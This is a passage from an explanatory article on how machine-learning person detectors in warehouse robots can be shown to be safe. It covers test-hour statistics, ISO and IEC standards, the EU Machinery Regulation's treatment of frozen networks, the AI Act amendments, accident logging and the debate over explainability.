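When a camera cable breaks, the image disappears, a self-test detects the fault and the robot stops. But if a network labels a crouching worker as a crate, the camera, computer and program may all be working as built and pass every self-test. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, treats this kind of error as a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman uses in his analysis of the San Francisco accident.

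Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to gather evidence that few hazardous situations remain undiscovered, which is the hardest part because they can't list situations they haven't thought of. The standard doesn't cover warehouse robots, but their makers can use the same method.

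In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in a journal of the German accident insurers, Beckers (2025) concludes that classical methods can't rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. Tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect a network's output, and engineers can't test every possible situation. The requirements of ISO 13849 and the more general IEC 61508 still apply, but Beckers finds that their methods only partly transfer to AI.

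### Proof by testing

Engineers who can't calculate a failure rate could try to measure it. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

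A robot would need to run for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that it has fewer than one per million hours. The table gives the same calculation for the upper limit of each performance level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
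| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million | 340 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test for level d would have to last 4.7 million hours. ISO 13849-1 applies these rates to hardware failures, not to a network's wrong outputs. The table therefore shows how much testing would give comparable evidence, which is more than the standard requires.

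Hours when nobody is near the robot provide little evidence of how reliably it detects people. If ten people approach it every hour, one dangerous failure per million hours means one missed person in ten million approaches. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million approaches without a miss. Testers who staged an approach every ten seconds would need nine and a half years, and results from a few testers in one hall would still be weak evidence of how well the robot detects strangers elsewhere.

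A thousand robots running day and night reach three million hours in 125 days, but if they all work in similar warehouses, they mostly repeat the same conditions. Retraining produces a new network that can make different errors, so hours from the old version count only in part. Someone also has to notice the failures, and a robot that fails to detect a person but happens not to hit them may record nothing unusual.

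Such a fleet would also expose people to the robots before anyone had shown that the robots were safe. A manufacturer could avoid this by relying on a certified laser scanner for protection, running the perception model alongside it, and counting the people the scanner detects but the model misses. Beckers recommends a similar arrangement, in which AI serves as an assistance function that doesn't formally count toward the required risk reduction. The AI can only supplement existing protections and must not create new hazards. Workers may benefit from the AI now, but the manufacturer can't remove the scanner.

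Simulation can produce millions of hours of testing, including rare combinations such as a crouching worker in fog. But results can change on real images, as they did for one of the rescue robot's models, so engineers can't simply add simulated hours to real ones. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving there are none, because engineers can check a simulated miss by recreating it with the real robot.

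### Standards for robots and for AI

The current edition of ISO 10218, from 2025, specifies the required reliability of individual safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition did, and sets limits on force and pressure for contact between robots and people. It has no method of its own for validating a trained network. A manufacturer that uses such a network to detect people must still show that the function is reliable enough, which again raises the problem of test hours.

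ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would set them.

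ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Manufacturers have to argue that the AI is safe enough, using evidence about its training data, tests and performance in use. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a detector.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 to machinery newly placed on the EU market. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers factory and warehouse robots, but not cars. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. A fixed speed limit therefore takes priority over a detector meant to make high speed safe.

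The regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. It doesn't specify whether a wrong label from a correctly running network is such an error. If the state of the art doesn't allow manufacturers to meet an objective, they must come as close as possible.

How strictly an outside body must check a perception model depends partly on whether the model performs a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. For example, a model performs a safety function if it stops a robot arm when someone comes near, but not if it only finds boxes for the arm to pick up. The manufacturer must still assess what happens if the box-finding model mistakes a hand for a box.

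The regulation lists two groups of products for special checks. Part A includes safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must always check these. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can certify Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must check these products too.

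When a robot contains a self-evolving system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). But the danger of a perception error also depends on the planner, the robot's speed and its brakes. The manufacturer remains responsible for assessing how they work together.

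### Does a frozen network evolve?

Most perception models are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change after installation. The testing firm Intertek (2025) notes that only a small subset of AI applications keep learning during operation. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the strictest checks will apply to very little current perception software.

In *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, the lawyers Launer and Karrasch (2026) take the view that the European Union's provisions on third-party checks of safety software do not cover a fully trained system that no longer develops. The preamble to the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) supports this view, because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions" from those provisions.

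Intertek reads the regulation more broadly, so that a system trained before deployment still counts if it has an inherent capability to adapt its behaviour based on what it learned. The preamble also offers some support for this reading, because it justifies outside checks by characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which frozen networks share. The exemption also arguably doesn't fit a frozen network, since nobody programmed its rules.

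The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours Launer and Karrasch. Intertek's test is also hard to apply, because any classifier gives different outputs for different inputs, and it is unclear when that counts as adapting. But excluding frozen networks would leave a large gap in the checks the preamble calls for. A manufacturer could also retrain its model every month and install a new frozen network each time. According to the preamble, the original risk assessment should cover such updates if the manufacturer foresees them.

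German experts draw a similar line between frozen and continuously learning models. DGUV Test, a testing and certification organisation, has a principle that continuously learning systems must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that a YOLO detector trained once offline is not adaptive in the sense of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Such a detector can still fall under the Act, because Launer and Karrasch point out that the Act covers AI systems whether or not they can adapt.

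Whether a frozen person detector needs an outside check depends on how it reaches the market. If it is sold separately, it would probably fall under Part B and still need assessment by a notified body until a harmonised standard covers it. If a robot maker builds the detector into its own machine, it might need no outside check, because the Part B entry for person detection seems to cover only devices sold separately.

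The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the editors had not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text, and courts would presumably do the same for frozen networks.

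### The AI Act's postponed duties

The dispute also affects how the AI Act applies, because the Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that AI in regulated products is high-risk only if it is relevant to safety and the law requires a third-party assessment. A frozen detector that needs no notified body under the Machinery Regulation would therefore not be classified as high-risk.

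In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

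*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new provisions. The added requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until they apply, manufacturers of learned safety functions will work under the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, which contain few details about trained networks.

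*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the change for machinery as long contentious. Supporters can point to less duplication. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says manufacturers should in principle avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act. *AI Omnibus deal*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the package a rollback of safeguards. For machinery, the outcome depends on what the Commission writes, which by law must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

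### Which records must exist after an accident?

All machines under the Machinery Regulation must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also record data about their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. A machine with a frozen detector might not need this second log, depending on how the dispute over frozen networks is resolved.

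Both logs serve only to show authorities, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This EU regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. The new EU product liability rules may help, since Launer and Karrasch note that a manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, so a worker may win without anyone explaining the network's error.

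The Machinery Regulation also contains something close to a duty to explain. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A display that reads "stopping: person ahead" would probably comply. The operator would learn why the robot is stopping but not why the network detected a person, and the display couldn't report a person the network missed.

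In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, under an order issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. The duty applies if the system was active within 30 seconds of the crash. A report describes the vehicle, the conditions, the injuries and the course of events, but needn't include the perception model's outputs. The order doesn't cover warehouse robots. Employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety agency within eight hours, but needn't include sensor data.

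UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires a recorder that stores the times of events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require raw sensor data? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, all machines | Log of interventions and safety software versions, for five years | No |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on safety-related decisions, for one year | Not specified |
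| UN Regulation 157 | Times of driving-system events | No |
| NHTSA order | Report of certain crashes | No |

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued for a more complete record, with every robot carrying the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out what led to an accident. The comparison with aviation also shows that a recorder is of limited use without investigators who have access to it and publish what they find. For most robots there is no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigated the accident in Tempe.

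### A log that allows a replay

To replay a perception error, investigators need to give the same model the same input and obtain the same output. A list of labels and speeds isn't enough. The log would need to hold:

- the sensor data as the model received it, without lossy compression, since small changes can alter the output
- the exact weights and software version, with all thresholds, camera settings and numerical precision
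- the state of the tracker and any other memory when the recording begins
- every candidate box with its logits, including those below the threshold
- the planner's predictions and commands, and the robot's actual movements, all on one clock

Investigators can check the replay by comparing its scores with those in the log. If the scores differ, something is missing, and any experiment on the replayed model may be misleading. If they match, investigators can test altered inputs, as in the orange vest example, and check whether a missed person had a low-scoring box or none at all.

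The sensor data takes up by far the most space. Uncompressed images from six cameras like those on the nuScenes cars take up about 311 megabytes a second, or almost 10 petabytes a year. A robot can't keep that much, but it could continuously overwrite a short recording and save it when something happens. Thirty seconds would take about 9 gigabytes. A thousand candidate boxes per image, each with ten logits and a position, would add only about 1%.

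Such a recorder needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the perception model. If the model misses a person and the robot brushes past them, the model's output won't mark the moment as important. Contact sensors, sudden changes in motor current and an emergency stop button could serve as triggers. Cameras also record workers who are only walking past, so operators would have to limit who can view the recordings and how long they are stored.

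### Should explanation be a condition of use?

Some people argue that nobody should rely on a machine for safety if its errors can't be explained. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) points out that manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their products, but that designers of complex neural-network systems often can't satisfactorily explain why a system behaved as it did, even afterwards. The amount of testing needed strengthens this argument. If nobody can test a detector for three million hours, evidence that it recognises people by their bodies and not by their orange vests would be a reason to expect it to work on people it hasn't encountered. An unexplained error may also recur in every robot that runs the same model.

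Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that explanations added to an opaque model often misrepresent what it computes, and that people should use models they can understand from the start. Such models are easier to make when the input is a short list of facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, than when it is 1.44 million pixels.

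London (2019) argues against putting explainability ahead of accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, a detector that demonstrably misses fewer people is better than one that misses more but is easier to explain. Licensing authorities likewise test how people drive, although drivers can't say exactly how they recognise a pedestrian.

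A legal duty to explain could also do harm if manufacturers met it with attribution maps, which have the weaknesses described earlier. An inspector might approve a dangerous detector because its attribution map looked plausible.

But the comparison with medicine assumes that the test evidence exists. A drug trial can measure a common benefit in a few thousand patients, but a safety function may have to fail less than once in a million hours, which is much harder to test. Test evidence can be enough when the failure-rate requirement is less strict, or when a scanner or a force limit protects people if the detector fails. Neither current tests nor current explanations seem strong enough to justify relying on a detector as the only protection against a serious injury.

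A more achievable requirement would be that errors can be reconstructed. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer could stage a missed detection and have an independent laboratory try to reproduce the output from the log. This would establish which component failed and let others test possible causes, though it would not show why the network had learned to make the error. None of the rules described above requires this.
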